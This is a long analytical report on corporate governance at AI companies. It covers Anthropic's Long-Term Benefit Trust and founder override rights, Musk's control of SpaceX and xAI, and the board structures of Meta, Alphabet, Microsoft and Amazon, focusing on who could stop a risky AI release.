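Anthropic depends less on any one investor's cash than OpenAI did in 2023, so its directors would have more time. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, and it expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering. Zinner puts its required payments in the 12 months from September at $70.7 billion. No supplier could quickly leave it short of cash, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft all rent it computers, and any of them could offer jobs to staff who wanted to leave.

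### Replacing a director whom the trust elected

If the founders wanted to remove Hastings for opposing the release of a new model, their 50.1% would not let them, because only the holder of the Class T share can elect and remove the trust's directors. Public shareholders could not remove him either, even if they all joined the founders.

The trustees could remove Hastings. Four of the five trustee positions were filled when Anthropic published the final prospectus. If the trustees decide such questions by majority, as they do when they appoint new trustees, three of the four would have to agree, and a 2–2 split would leave Hastings in place. Three votes could also replace a director who had become too close to the founders with a stricter one, unless the seat was the one that needs further approval.

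The founders have the equivalent power over the other three seats. Four of them, who together own less than 6% of the equity, can direct the Class F share to replace Razavi, Dario Amodei or Daniela Amodei, and the trust has no say.

Some decisions, such as selling the company, need the support of both the trust's directors and the founders. In Delaware, a merger normally requires approval from the board and then from shareholders with a majority of the votes, so the trust's directors could refuse to propose a sale, and the founders could vote down one that the directors had proposed.

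### Overruling the trust

The founders and employees together can still overrule the trust, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. This makes Class E shares important. Employees get these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, and can vote them only on a few special matters.

The idea of an override dates from the trust's creation. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a failsafe that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic argued that the trust was an experiment and that someone had to be able to correct mistakes in its design. The required supermajority was to grow as the trust gained power over the board.

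The founders need the employees' votes to override the trust, so their own 50.1% seems not to be enough. Outside investors have less than 49.9% between them, so they cannot win a general vote on an override without the founders. If the override follows the usual procedure for changing a Delaware company's charter, the board would also have to propose it. The trust appointed four of the seven directors, so at least one of those four would have to side with the founders, and the trustees could try to remove that director first.

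At OpenAI in 2023, the employees had no vote and forced the board to back down by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have a legal route to much the same result. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei and most of the staff objected, the founders and employees could take away the trust's power to elect those directors and then bring him back, without anyone having to resign. This would be more orderly, but the staff would again be deciding without necessarily knowing what the directors knew. The prospect of being overruled may discourage the directors from acting.

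The employees with the most votes will be those who have given up the most stock, so they have less of their own money at stake than OpenAI's staff had before the share sale in 2023. They may still care about the share price, because a higher price means more money for their chosen charities.

### When the founders leave

The founders' control has no fixed end date, but a sunset clause ends it after enough of them have gone. According to Libnanews' *Antropico*, an Italian account of the final prospectus, a 450-day period begins once the number of eligible founders has fallen to three and stayed there for 90 consecutive days. When that period ends, almost 18 months after the number fell to three, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Lichtenberg, writing about the October filing, gives the trigger as fewer than three founders. Under the terms Libnanews describes, two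 of the three remaining founders could direct 50.1% of the general vote until the share expired.

Tying the sunset to departures avoids the arbitrary deadline that Fisch and Davidoff Solomon object to. It could also let founders in their thirties and forties keep control for decades, long after investors tend to stop valuing it.

After that, Class A shareholders will elect the three seats that the founders now control, while the trust keeps its four. The board will also become staggered, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms. KSL links this to Anthropic's concern that AI could fall into the wrong hands, because a staggered board slows down a hostile takeover. This protection is hardly necessary while the trust holds four seats, since a buyer who won the other three would still be in the minority. It would matter if the trust no longer controlled those seats, because the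 seven directors would be in groups of two, two and three, and a buyer would need to win at two annual meetings to get a majority.

The employees' Class E shares expire together with the founders' share. After that, the two groups could no longer overrule the trust, and thezvi expects it to run Anthropic from then on. But he expects the shares to expire well after the company thinks AI will have transformed the world. On that timetable, the two groups could still overrule the trust during the years when its judgment matters most.

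### The trustees and their record

Anthropic chose the first five trustees in 2023, and the trustees have since chosen their successors by majority vote. They must tell the board's nominating committee before appointing anyone, so Daniela Amodei hears of a candidate before the appointment. Trustees serve one-year terms and can stay indefinitely.

The trust has four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs it and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, is the only original trustee still serving. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Bernanke joined in June, according to Anthropic, and Stubbs in October, so half of the trustees had served for less than six months when the company listed.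 Paul Christiano, another original trustee, is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge whose appointment Anthropic announced early in 2026, was no longer a trustee by October.

The trust gained its power over the board in stages. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic had promised the trust a majority of the board within four years, and the trust got one in just under three.

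Trustees also receive advance notice of certain important board decisions. This could give them time to replace directors before a decision takes effect, if they understand the notice and are willing to act within days.

The trust's publicly known actions have mostly been appointments. It has not openly removed a director or opposed the company's leaders, even in a year when Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and paused some of its work. The trustees may have been satisfied, raised objections in private, or not looked closely enough. Nobody is known to have tested the board's power to dismiss the chief executive.

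### Who can sue over the public benefit

Anthropic's charter defines its public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. As at any public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue if the directors neglect that benefit, and Anthropic's listing has made it far easier for shareholders to qualify to sue.

A private company's shareholders need a 2% stake, which would have been close to $30 billion of stock at the offer price of $83. Now $2 million is enough, which was about 22,500 shares at the closing price on 20 November. One wealthy employee could hold that many, and so could a group of investors worried about safety. The trust could not qualify with its own share, which has no economic value, so its remedy is to replace the directors.

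A lawsuit would still be hard to win, because courts give directors wide discretion over how to balance the competing interests. The strongest case would be against directors who had never considered the public benefit. Investors can also use the same rule to argue that the board was too cautious and gave too little weight to their returns.

### Too much power, or too little?

Anthropic says in its filing that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and it wants to protect them from investors who might press for quick profits. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company warned buyers its decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". The trust is supposed to guard against the founders misjudging the balance between mission and profit. Its trustees gain nothing from a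 higher share price, so they should be more willing to accept a costly delay.

Fried and Reiter object to such arrangements because they let unelected guardians override investors. Anthropic's investors cannot elect or remove trustees. If the trustees chose poor directors, shareholders could lose hundreds of billions of dollars and would have little recourse except to sell. Trustees could mean well but lack competence, and without a financial stake they would lose nothing if the company failed.

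One answer to the charge of unfairness is that nobody had to buy the shares. The trust was more than three years old by the time of the offering, the prospectus disclosed who would hold the votes, and the stock still closed above its offer price on 20 November. Lichtenberg also cites figures showing that technology companies with several share classes have outperformed comparable stocks in their first three years. This is a good answer, though less so for people whose pension funds have to buy whatever is in an index, and it doesn't show that the trustees will choose well.

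Other critics think the trust is too weak. Thezvi calls it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its membership supports his view. Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety. They can appoint specialists to the board, but so far they have mostly appointed experienced business leaders. The trustees also depend on the company for much of their information, and the people they are meant to restrain can overrule them if enough employees agree.

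Anthropic can reply that trustees need good judgment about people more than technical knowledge, and that a body which chooses its own members should not have unlimited power. The second point also partly answers Fried and Reiter, since the override means that the trustees do not have final authority. But the override gives that authority to the founders and staff, leaves outside investors with no say unless the founders agree with them, and does nothing for the public.

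The objection that the trust is too weak seems to me more serious for safety, because it applies when the founders want to do something dangerous and the staff support them, which is the situation the trust exists for. The trust has more influence when the founders disagree among themselves or employees have doubts. Four directors could then stop a release or dismiss the chief executive with a reasonable chance that the decision would stand. Filling the vacant trustee seat with someone who can judge the company's safety evidence would improve that chance, and the trustees can do it without asking the founders.

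## What can a board do when one founder is chairman, chief executive and controlling shareholder?

Elon Musk is SpaceX's chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer, and has about 82% of the votes. The other directors cannot dismiss him because SpaceX's charter reserves that power for the holders of its Class B shares, and he has more than 90% of those. By contrast, Tarn AI's directors could dismiss its founder, who has 55% of the votes, and she would be out of the job until she replaced them.

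SpaceX's board can still turn down a deal with one of Musk's other companies, set his pay or vote to hold back an AI model, but he can then replace the directors who opposed him. In early 2026 SpaceX bought his AI company, xAI, and the board granted him shares that he can vote before he earns them. Those shares carry about a fifth of all the votes.

### How much Musk owns and how much he controls

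SpaceX sold shares to the public at $135 each and expected trading to begin on 12 June 2026, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The public's Class A shares have one vote each, and Class B shares have ten. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put Musk's voting power at 85.1% before the offering. SpaceX's prospectus, in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, gives lower figures for his voting power after the offering. Its share counts show how much of the equity he holds.

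| Measure after the offering | Musk's share |
|---|---|
| All votes | 82.4% (82.3% if the underwriters bought all the extra shares on offer to them) |
| All votes, counting options he could soon exercise | 84.4% |
| Class B shares | 91.6% |
| Equity, counting shares he has yet to earn | About 46% |
| Equity, leaving those shares out | About 40% |

Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors on their own, rounded up, as long as any Class B share exists. On a board of eight, they fill five seats. All shareholders vote together on the other three, and Musk's 82% of the vote decides those too.

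Selling shares would barely weaken Musk's control of the five board seats. Class B shares generally convert to Class A when sold, but he has 1.3 billion Class B shares that he has yet to earn, and everyone else together has fewer than 500 million. Once the first-year ban on his sales ends, he could sell every share he fully owns and still outvote all other Class B holders with the unearned ones.

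### Removing Musk from his posts

Only a majority of the Class B shares, voting separately, can remove Musk as a director, chair or chief executive. He controls that vote, so he would stay even if all seven other directors, every public shareholder and every other Class B holder wanted him out. Mint calls it nearly impossible to fire him without his support. The only leadership posts the prospectus mentions when explaining the rule are chair and chief executive, so the board may be able to remove him as chief technical officer, his third title, but he would still run the company.

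Directors still have their ordinary power to make decisions for the company. Suppose xAI's testers reported that a new model could break into computer networks, and Musk wanted to release it anyway. Five votes out of eight could stop him, and SpaceX counts five of its directors as independent. But two of those five hold Class B seats, so Musk could replace them with people who agreed with him. If the two other directors who aren't independent also sided with him, the board would approve the release by five votes to three.

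### Eight directors and their ties

| Director | Who elects the seat | Independent, according to the board | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Class B | No | Founder, chair and chief executive |
| Gwynne Shotwell | Class B | No | SpaceX's president and chief operating officer |
| Antonio Gracias | Class B | No | Runs Valor, an investment firm that leases equipment to xAI |
| Donald Harrison | Class B | Yes | Executive at Google, which has invested in SpaceX and competes with xAI |
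| Luke Nosek | Class B | Yes | Co-founder of PayPal, as is Musk |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | All shareholders | Yes | Tesla director |
| Randy Glein | All shareholders | Yes | Runs DFJ Growth, an investor in SpaceX |
| Steve Jurvetson | All shareholders | Yes | Tesla director from 2009 to 2020 |

A majority of the board therefore meets Nasdaq's independence test, although a controlled company does not need an independent majority. SpaceX does use its controlled-company exemption for the committee on pay and nominations, which Ehrenpreis chairs. Gracias and Nosek also sit on it. The trial judge in *Tornetta v. Musk* found that neither Ehrenpreis nor Gracias was independent of Musk with respect to his 2018 Tesla pay award, and both now recommend or approve his pay at SpaceX.

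The audit committee, which has no such exemption, started with Glein and Jurvetson and had a year to add a third member. It oversees the accounts and legal compliance, and it can hire its own advisers. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, SpaceX did not plan a separate safety committee for its listing. The board can create one later, but for now directors have no obvious way to learn of a worrying test result except through managers.

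### Buying the founder's AI company

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, the year after xAI took over X (formerly Twitter). Musk was chief executive of both SpaceX and xAI and sat on both boards, and SpaceX treats the two in its accounts as companies under common control. A higher price favoured xAI's shareholders at the expense of SpaceX's. Musk owned shares in both, so his own interest depended on which company he owned more of.

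Gracias would have been a poor choice to serve on a committee of disinterested directors reviewing the deal. His firm, Valor, leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary under three contracts worth about $20.2 billion in total, and xAI's subsidiaries were already making payments in 2025. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries now guarantees those payments, which probably makes them safer for Valor.

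The purchase also changed what SpaceX's other shareholders own. According to Reuters, AI accounted for $12.7 billion of the combined company's $20.7 billion of capital spending in 2025. Starlink, the satellite internet business, made an operating profit of $4.42 billion and subsidised much of the AI spending, but the company as a whole lost $4.94 billion.

SpaceX's audit committee now reviews deals between the company and its directors, executives or large shareholders, under a written policy that SpaceX planned to adopt with its listing. The committee can reject a deal, and members with an interest in it take no part. This is probably the strongest check the board has left, and the committee will have plenty to review. xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, and SpaceX and Tesla are working together on projects whose financial terms they had not settled by June.

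The policy has two large gaps. It treats some transactions, including executives' pay, as approved in advance, so the audit committee does not review them. The charter also allows Musk to compete with SpaceX, and it gives up SpaceX's claim to certain business opportunities that come to him. If he took a promising AI project to Tesla, SpaceX's directors would have little legal ground to object.

### Pay that depends on Mars

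Musk's salary has been $54,080 since 2019. SpaceX had no pay committee before its listing, so the full board was responsible for his pay. He received two large awards in 2026.

| | January award | March award |
|---|---|---|
| Class B shares | 1 billion | 302 million |
| Market value required | $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, in 15 steps | $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, in 12 steps |
| Other condition | A permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars | Data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year |

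Musk earns part of an award only if SpaceX reaches one of the market values, meets the other condition and still employs him. The offer price valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, which already exceeded the first three market values in the January award, so the Mars colony is likely the harder condition. None of the targets concerns the safety of xAI's models.

He can vote all 1.3 billion shares in the meantime. He would still have more than three quarters of the votes without them, but they protect his control if he sells other shares.

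The March award replaced one that xAI had granted him before the merger. He had already earned 25.2 million Class A shares under the old award, worth about $3.4 billion at the offer price, and could have earned more by raising the company's value. He gave all this up for shares that also depend on the data centres, and he received three billion votes immediately. The exchange benefited other shareholders by making his pay harder to earn, but it also made it more difficult for them to outvote him.

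### Where a shareholder can sue

In March 2026 a federal jury in California decided a class action brought by investors, finding that Musk had broken securities law with two statements he made in 2022 while trying to buy Twitter. Musk has challenged the judgment. SpaceX's bylaws bar its own shareholders from bringing class actions and take away their right to a jury.

The bylaws also require shareholders to bring almost any dispute with the company, its directors or its controller to the Texas Business Court. They then set out what happens if judges disagree:

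1. If another court refuses to transfer a case to the Business Court, the case goes to private arbitration.
2. If a court rules that the shareholder does not have to accept arbitration, a federal court in Houston hears the case.
3. If the federal court lacks jurisdiction, the case goes to the state courts of Harris County, Texas.

Each step requires a ruling that nobody can appeal, so a shareholder could spend years finding out where to sue. SpaceX acknowledges that part of the plan is untested. Federal law allows only federal courts to hear claims under the Securities Exchange Act, the main law against misleading investors, but SpaceX argues that shareholders can waive this requirement.

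SpaceX also adopted the full 3% threshold for derivative suits, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offer price. Among the holders listed in the June prospectus, only Musk and Gracias had enough stock to sue alone. SpaceX applies the same 3% minimum to shareholder proposals.

Shareholders who reach the threshold must still prove, under the Texas law that SpaceX has adopted, that a director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Directors who were merely careless about AI safety would probably win. SpaceX can also ask a court at the start of a deal to rule that the directors reviewing it are independent, and anyone who disputed that ruling later would need new facts.

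### What investors accepted, and what they asked for

Mint describes the structure as a remedy for some of Musk's frustrations at Tesla, where shareholders have repeatedly sued and activists have called for his dismissal. A founder who does not have to worry about either can fund projects that take decades. The company also benefits from the freedom over pay that David Larcker described to Dastin and colleagues.

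Musk's large stake makes this argument stronger at SpaceX than at many dual-class companies, because he would bear much of the cost of his own mistakes. However, he could sell most of that stake and keep control. He also runs Tesla and has other companies, and SpaceX warns investors that he does not work for it full-time. Directors can ask for more of his attention, but they cannot threaten to replace him.

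Investors knew these terms when they bought $75 billion of stock, because the prospectus states on its cover that Musk would control the outcome of shareholder votes. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue then rose 92% to $7.81 billion. The shares closed at $125.33 that day, below the offer price, and fell more than 8% in after-hours trading, but eight weeks of trading provides very little evidence about governance, whether the price rises or falls.

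Before the sale, the Council of Institutional Investors objected in a letter to Musk and his board, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). The council, which represents pension funds and other asset owners with about $5.2 trillion between them, was concerned that the provisions on votes, directors and lawsuits would together leave public shareholders with little ability to hold anyone to account. It accepted that companies led by founders can create substantial value and did not doubt that SpaceX could raise money.

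The council asked for one vote per share or, failing that, a sunset clause that would end the extra votes within seven years unless each class of shareholders voted to keep them. It also wanted two thirds of the directors to be independent, and an independent chair or a lead independent director with the right to approve agendas, meeting schedules and the information sent to the board. The letter wrongly says the offering would raise Musk's voting power from 85.1% to 88.4%, while the filing it cites shows a slight fall to 84.4%.

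A sunset clause would do more than the council's other fallback requests, because it is the only one that would eventually let other shareholders outvote Musk. Without one, his heirs might inherit the power to choose most of the board, since Class B shares keep their ten votes in some transfers within a family. A strong lead independent director would help sooner, because someone other than Musk could then put a safety report on the agenda.

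As at Anthropic, investors who complain later can fairly be told that they accepted how the company is controlled when they bought their shares, but the people an unsafe AI model might harm never agreed to the founder's control.

### Pressure from outside the company

The SEC settlement that barred Musk from chairing Tesla for three years does not stop him from chairing SpaceX, but a regulator could seek similar terms if he broke securities law there. The US government can also end its contracts with SpaceX when it chooses, and the company needs federal licences to launch rockets.

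Customers may have some influence too. Anthropic, one of xAI's main rivals, has a contract to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios. A year of those payments would equal about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. A customer of that size can ask for things that a shareholder with the same money at stake cannot, though its leverage depends on how easily either side can end the contract. But Anthropic needs the computing power and the government needs SpaceX's rockets, so neither has much reason to risk a dispute with Musk over the safety of xAI's models.

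## How do the boards of Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon compare?

Most directors at all four companies are independent. At Microsoft and Amazon, they could dismiss the chief executive, and no founder would have the votes to reverse the decision. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has 60.8% of the votes and could replace any director who opposed him. Larry Page and Sergey Brin could do the same at Alphabet if they agreed.

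| | Meta | Alphabet | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Mark Zuckerberg, founder | John Hennessy, independent | Satya Nadella | Jeff Bezos, founder and executive chair |
| Chief executive | Mark Zuckerberg | Sundar Pichai | Satya Nadella | Andy Jassy |
| Lead independent director | Robert Kimmitt | None needed | Sandra Peterson | Jamie Gorelick |
| Founders' equity | 13.5% | About 7%, counting all ten-vote shares | No founder on the board | Under 10% |
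| Founders' votes | 60.8% | Just over half | No founder on the board | Under 10% |
| Independent directors | 11 of 12 | 7 of 10 | 12 of 13 | 9 of 11 |

Meta and Microsoft combine the roles of chair and chief executive, while Alphabet and Amazon separate them. Founders hold most of the votes at Meta and Alphabet, but no shareholder has a majority at Microsoft or Amazon. The share of independent directors is a poor indicator of who is in charge, since Meta has a higher share than Alphabet or Amazon.

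### Meta's lead director and its controlling founder

Mark Zuckerberg has been Meta's chief executive since 2004 and its chair since 2012. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the board combines the two roles because nobody knows the business better than he does and because he has so much invested in its success. To balance his power, the independent directors appoint a lead independent director each year. The current one is Robert Kimmitt, a former deputy secretary of the US Treasury.

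Kimmitt formally has most of the powers of an independent chair. He can put items on the agenda without Zuckerberg's consent, and he can call special meetings of the whole board and separate meetings of the independent directors. He also leads Zuckerberg's performance evaluation. Chen and Ma found that control over meetings and agendas made a lead director more effective. Meta pays Kimmitt an extra $150,000 a year for the role, about three times the S&P 500 average for lead directors and close to what an independent chair receives.

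Meta also has an independent committee for pay and nominations, although controlled companies are not required to have one. The board can nominate only candidates the committee has recommended. But Zuckerberg can vote down those candidates, and Meta's bylaws let shareholders nominate their own.

Some of Meta's independent directors have had significant ties to Zuckerberg or the company:

- **Peggy Alford** chairs the pay and nominations committee. Until 2019 she was finance chief of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation that Zuckerberg founded with his wife.
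- **Hock Tan**, who left the board in May 2026, runs the chipmaker Broadcom. Meta paid Broadcom about $2.3 billion in 2025.
- **Marc Andreessen** has been a director since 2008. In 2025 Meta bought WaveForms AI, a start-up in which his investment firm owned a stake.

Meta's board decided that neither the payments to Broadcom nor the WaveForms purchase interfered with a director's judgment. Alford's former job does not disqualify her under Nasdaq's rules, but a Delaware judge might give it more weight.

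Meta's audit and privacy committee oversees whether the company's generative AI products comply with the law and company policy. It also oversees the accounts, tax, cybersecurity, privacy, children's safety and European regulation. None of its three members has made a career in AI. The committee met five times between its creation in June 2025 and the end of that year. A separate risk and strategy committee, which considers new technology and lines of business, met twice. Even diligent directors would have had little time at those meetings to consider the safety of a particular model.

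Unlike SpaceX's directors, Meta's can dismiss their founder as chief executive, because executive officers serve at the board's discretion. But he could then replace the directors and return, like Tarn AI's founder. The directors also have little to bargain with, because he takes a salary of $1 and no share awards, so he doesn't need their approval for a pay deal like Musk's.

If Meta's ten-vote shares ever fell below half of the total votes, Meta would switch to a staggered board. Other shareholders would then need two annual meetings to replace most of the directors, so they would not gain control of the board as soon as Mark Zuckerberg lost his majority.

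### How Meta's other shareholders vote

NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan asked shareholders in May 2026 to support one vote per share, phased in over seven years or another period the board could justify. Meta opposed the change, saying its structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term, but its own figures offer limited support for that. An investment of $100 in Meta at the end of 2020 was worth $243 five years later, compared with $445 for the companies it uses as peers. Those companies may have been in faster-growing businesses, so the comparison doesn't show that Zuckerberg's control held Meta back.

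The proposal lost heavily, with 1,312.7 million votes for and 3,647.7 million against, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Zuckerberg controlled 3,418.9 million votes. Assuming that he cast all of them against it, the result among other shareholders was:

- Votes against: 3,647.7 million − 3,418.9 million = 228.8 million
- Support: 1,312.7 / (1,312.7 + 228.8) = 85%

NorthStar put the equivalent figure for 2025 at 88%. The same calculation gives very different results for other proposals on the 2026 ballot.

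| Proposal | Support among all votes | Estimated support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executives' pay | 27.1% | 87% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85% |
| Publish results by class of share | 20.1% | 65% |
| Report on oversight of the data used in AI | 10.2% | 33% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |
| Report on linking executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11% |

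These percentages leave out abstentions. *Meta AGM Results* (corpgov) also subtracts Zuckerberg's votes to estimate how other investors voted. Estimates are needed because Meta does not publish results by share class. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged investors to vote for publishing them, and most investors other than Zuckerberg seem to have done so. Meta replied that its existing share ownership disclosures were enough.

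Zuckerberg's votes defeated the first three proposals in the table, but the other three would have failed anyway. Outside investors mostly want more power over Meta, but they gave much less support to proposals about AI and children. Meta would therefore not necessarily have been more cautious if they had controlled it instead of Zuckerberg.

Zuckerberg's votes also decided a board seat. John Elkann, who runs the Agnelli family's investment company Exor, got 83% of all votes cast in his election, but would have had about 45% without Zuckerberg's. Elkann was one of two directors who had attended less than 75% of their meetings the year before, which may explain much of the opposition. At a company without a controlling shareholder, a director who failed to win a majority would find it hard to stay.

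Meta's shareholders did not vote on an independent chair in either of the last two years. Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy Filing summary* lists the topics of the nine shareholder proposals in 2025, and none concerned the chair. Shareholders did vote on an independent chair in 2019, and campaigners estimated that 68% of outside investors supported it. Since then, investors may have concluded that an independent chair would achieve little while Zuckerberg elects the board. Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* let the directors separate the chair and chief executive roles without a shareholder vote.

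### Lawsuits and warnings about children

A derivative suit brought Meta's directors closer to a public examination of their conduct than any vote had. In 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, fined the company $5 billion the following year. Shareholders sued Zuckerberg, other executives and directors for about $8 billion on the company's behalf, arguing that they had failed to ensure that Facebook obeyed an earlier privacy order.

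The trial began in Delaware in July 2025 before Kathaleen McCormick, the judge who had cancelled Musk's pay award. The two sides settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg testified. The defendants denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $190 million, which NorthStar described as the second-largest settlement on record in a derivative suit over directors' oversight. The payment was about 2% of what the shareholders had sought. Because the case settled, the court did not decide whether the directors had failed.

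Reed Hastings, now Anthropic's lead independent director, was among the defendants because he had sat on Facebook's board until 2019. The case never reached a judgment, so it provides little evidence of how well or badly he performed there.

The FTC's settlement has had a more lasting effect on the board. It requires a group of independent directors to oversee Meta's privacy programme, and only the independent pay and nominations committee can recommend who joins or leaves that group. Meta must also hire an outside assessor, whose reports go to the directors. Zuckerberg cannot use his votes to remove these requirements. A regulator could demand a similar arrangement for AI safety, with directors the founder could not easily replace and a source of information that managers did not control.

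Shareholders had also warned Meta about children's safety, which was on the ballot in both 2025 and 2026. Proxy Impact, an investor advocacy group, asked the board in its *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) to study whether executives' pay should depend partly on progress on child safety. The board replied that it already prioritized children's safety and that the pay committee was best placed to decide how to reward executives.

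That proposal had only about 11% support among other investors, so it would have failed even at a company with one vote per share. Some investors who worry about children may have disliked tying pay to a target that managers could manipulate. Founder control does not explain why the directors opposed even a report. They could have acted on the warning without a vote, by commissioning the study themselves or asking the internal auditors to check what managers were telling them.

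### Alphabet's independent chair and its founders

Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford University, has been a director since 2004 and chair since 2018. He stood for re-election in June 2026 with nine others, including Page, Brin and Pichai (Alphabet, 2026). Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc (GOOGL) 2026 Annual Meeting* classifies the founders, Page and Brin, as not independent.

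There is no publicly known case of Hennessy and the other independent directors overruling the founders. He may have dissuaded them in private, or they may never have wanted anything he opposed. But after eight years without visible conflict, there is little evidence that the arrangement has restrained anyone.

Page and Brin's control is somewhat weaker than Zuckerberg's. Each has roughly a quarter of the votes, so neither can replace a director without support from the other or from many public shareholders. If one wanted to release a risky model and the other didn't, the independent directors could side with the cautious founder and probably keep their seats. Hennessy's control of the agenda would matter most in that situation, because he could make sure both founders and the other directors heard the evidence before anyone committed to a position.

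Alphabet's investors also want equal votes. A proposal for one vote per share got 31.1% of the vote in 2026. Ten-vote shares carried 58.9% of the voting power, so if all their holders opposed the proposal, at least three quarters of the votes from one-vote shares must have supported it. Boardroom Alpha also lists a 2026 proposal on the board's oversight of AI, which got less than a third as much support.

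Hennessy received 85% of the vote, the lowest support of any Alphabet director. If the holders of ten-vote shares all backed him, more than a third of the other votes went against him. Some investors believe directors who have served for two decades are no longer independent, and others may have been protesting the share structure. Either way, he owes his seat more to the founders than to the investors an independent chair is supposed to represent.

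#### Misconduct claims

In October 2018 the *New York Times* reported that Google had paid a senior executive about $90 million when he left in 2014, although the company had found a sexual misconduct claim against him credible. He denied the claim. About 20,000 employees walked out in protest, and shareholders brought derivative suits against the directors and founders.

Google had agreed to the payment before Hennessy became chair, but he had been on the board for ten years. In 2019 the directors formed a special committee to examine the lawsuits' claims. Alphabet settled in 2020, agreeing to spend $310 million over ten years on diversity and workplace programmes and to stop forcing employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration.

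The settlement brought real changes, but the independent chair deserves little of the credit, because the board set up its committee only after the press had exposed the payment, employees had walked out and shareholders had sued. Neither founder is known to have opposed the settlement, so it doesn't show whether the directors could have imposed one on them.

#### Brin's return

Brin stepped down as Alphabet's president in December 2019 but stayed on the board. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, he began working with Google's AI researchers again and contributed to its Gemini models. In early 2025, though he had not resumed his old executive post, he urged the Gemini team to work harder and recommended a 60-hour week.

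Brin's return made it less clear who was in charge. Pichai runs Alphabet and answers to a board that includes Brin. An engineer who gets a suggestion from a director with about a quarter of the votes may well treat it as an instruction, even if Pichai's managers have told her something else. As a director, Brin also helps judge work that he has influenced.

Brin's involvement also helps the board, because he can learn directly from researchers what other directors get from managers. The risk is that he decides which problems the rest of the board hears about. Hennessy could reduce this risk by asking for safety reports from people who do not work with Brin, and by having the independent directors discuss them without either founder present.

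### What Microsoft's and Amazon's boards could do

Microsoft's shares carry one vote each, and Nadella owns a tiny fraction of them. The board expanded to 13 members in May, when Carmine Di Sibio, a former head of the accounting firm EY, joined it and its audit and pay committees (Microsoft, 2026). Every member of those committees is independent, according to Microsoft's *Board Committees*, and Nadella is the only director who is not. Seven directors could normally dismiss him, and he would not have enough shareholder votes to override them afterwards.

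In 2013, Microsoft's directors pressed the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, to change the company faster, and he decided to leave. Ballmer and the chair, co-founder Bill Gates, owned less than 10% of the shares between them, so they could not have replaced the board by themselves. An investment firm with less than 1% had also been campaigning for change. At Meta, a similar campaign would need Zuckerberg's support to succeed.

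Gates left Microsoft's board in March 2020. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the following year that directors had decided he should go while they investigated his past relationship with an employee. His spokeswoman denied that his departure had anything to do with the inquiry. If the report is correct, the directors removed a founder who did not control a majority of the shareholder votes. Meta's directors could start a similar inquiry into Zuckerberg, but they could not make him leave the board.

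Microsoft's weakness is that all its current directors seem to have joined after Nadella became chief executive in 2014. By Coles and colleagues' measure, the whole board is co-opted, as it is at Meta. Unlike at Meta, other shareholders can replace the directors if the board becomes too loyal to Nadella, although large fund managers rarely try.

At Amazon, by contrast, three of the most influential independent directors joined while Bezos was chief executive, long before Jassy succeeded him in July 2021. That should make it easier for them to judge Jassy. But Bezos has now been executive chair for more than five years, about twice as long as average. He founded the company, knows the business better than any other director, and leads the board that evaluates Jassy.

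The trade union federation AFL-CIO asked for an independent chair at Amazon's 2026 meeting. Its representative pointed to Bezos's other businesses, some of which have contracts with Amazon, according to Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth*. The written proposal also cited an AI start-up that Bezos had co-founded and was helping to run, according to a copy from PRI, a UN-backed investor network. Amazon develops its own AI models and owns part of Anthropic, so a chair with his own AI company could have a conflict of interest over investments, suppliers or hiring. Gorelick can lead the discussion of such a conflict only after someone has noticed it.

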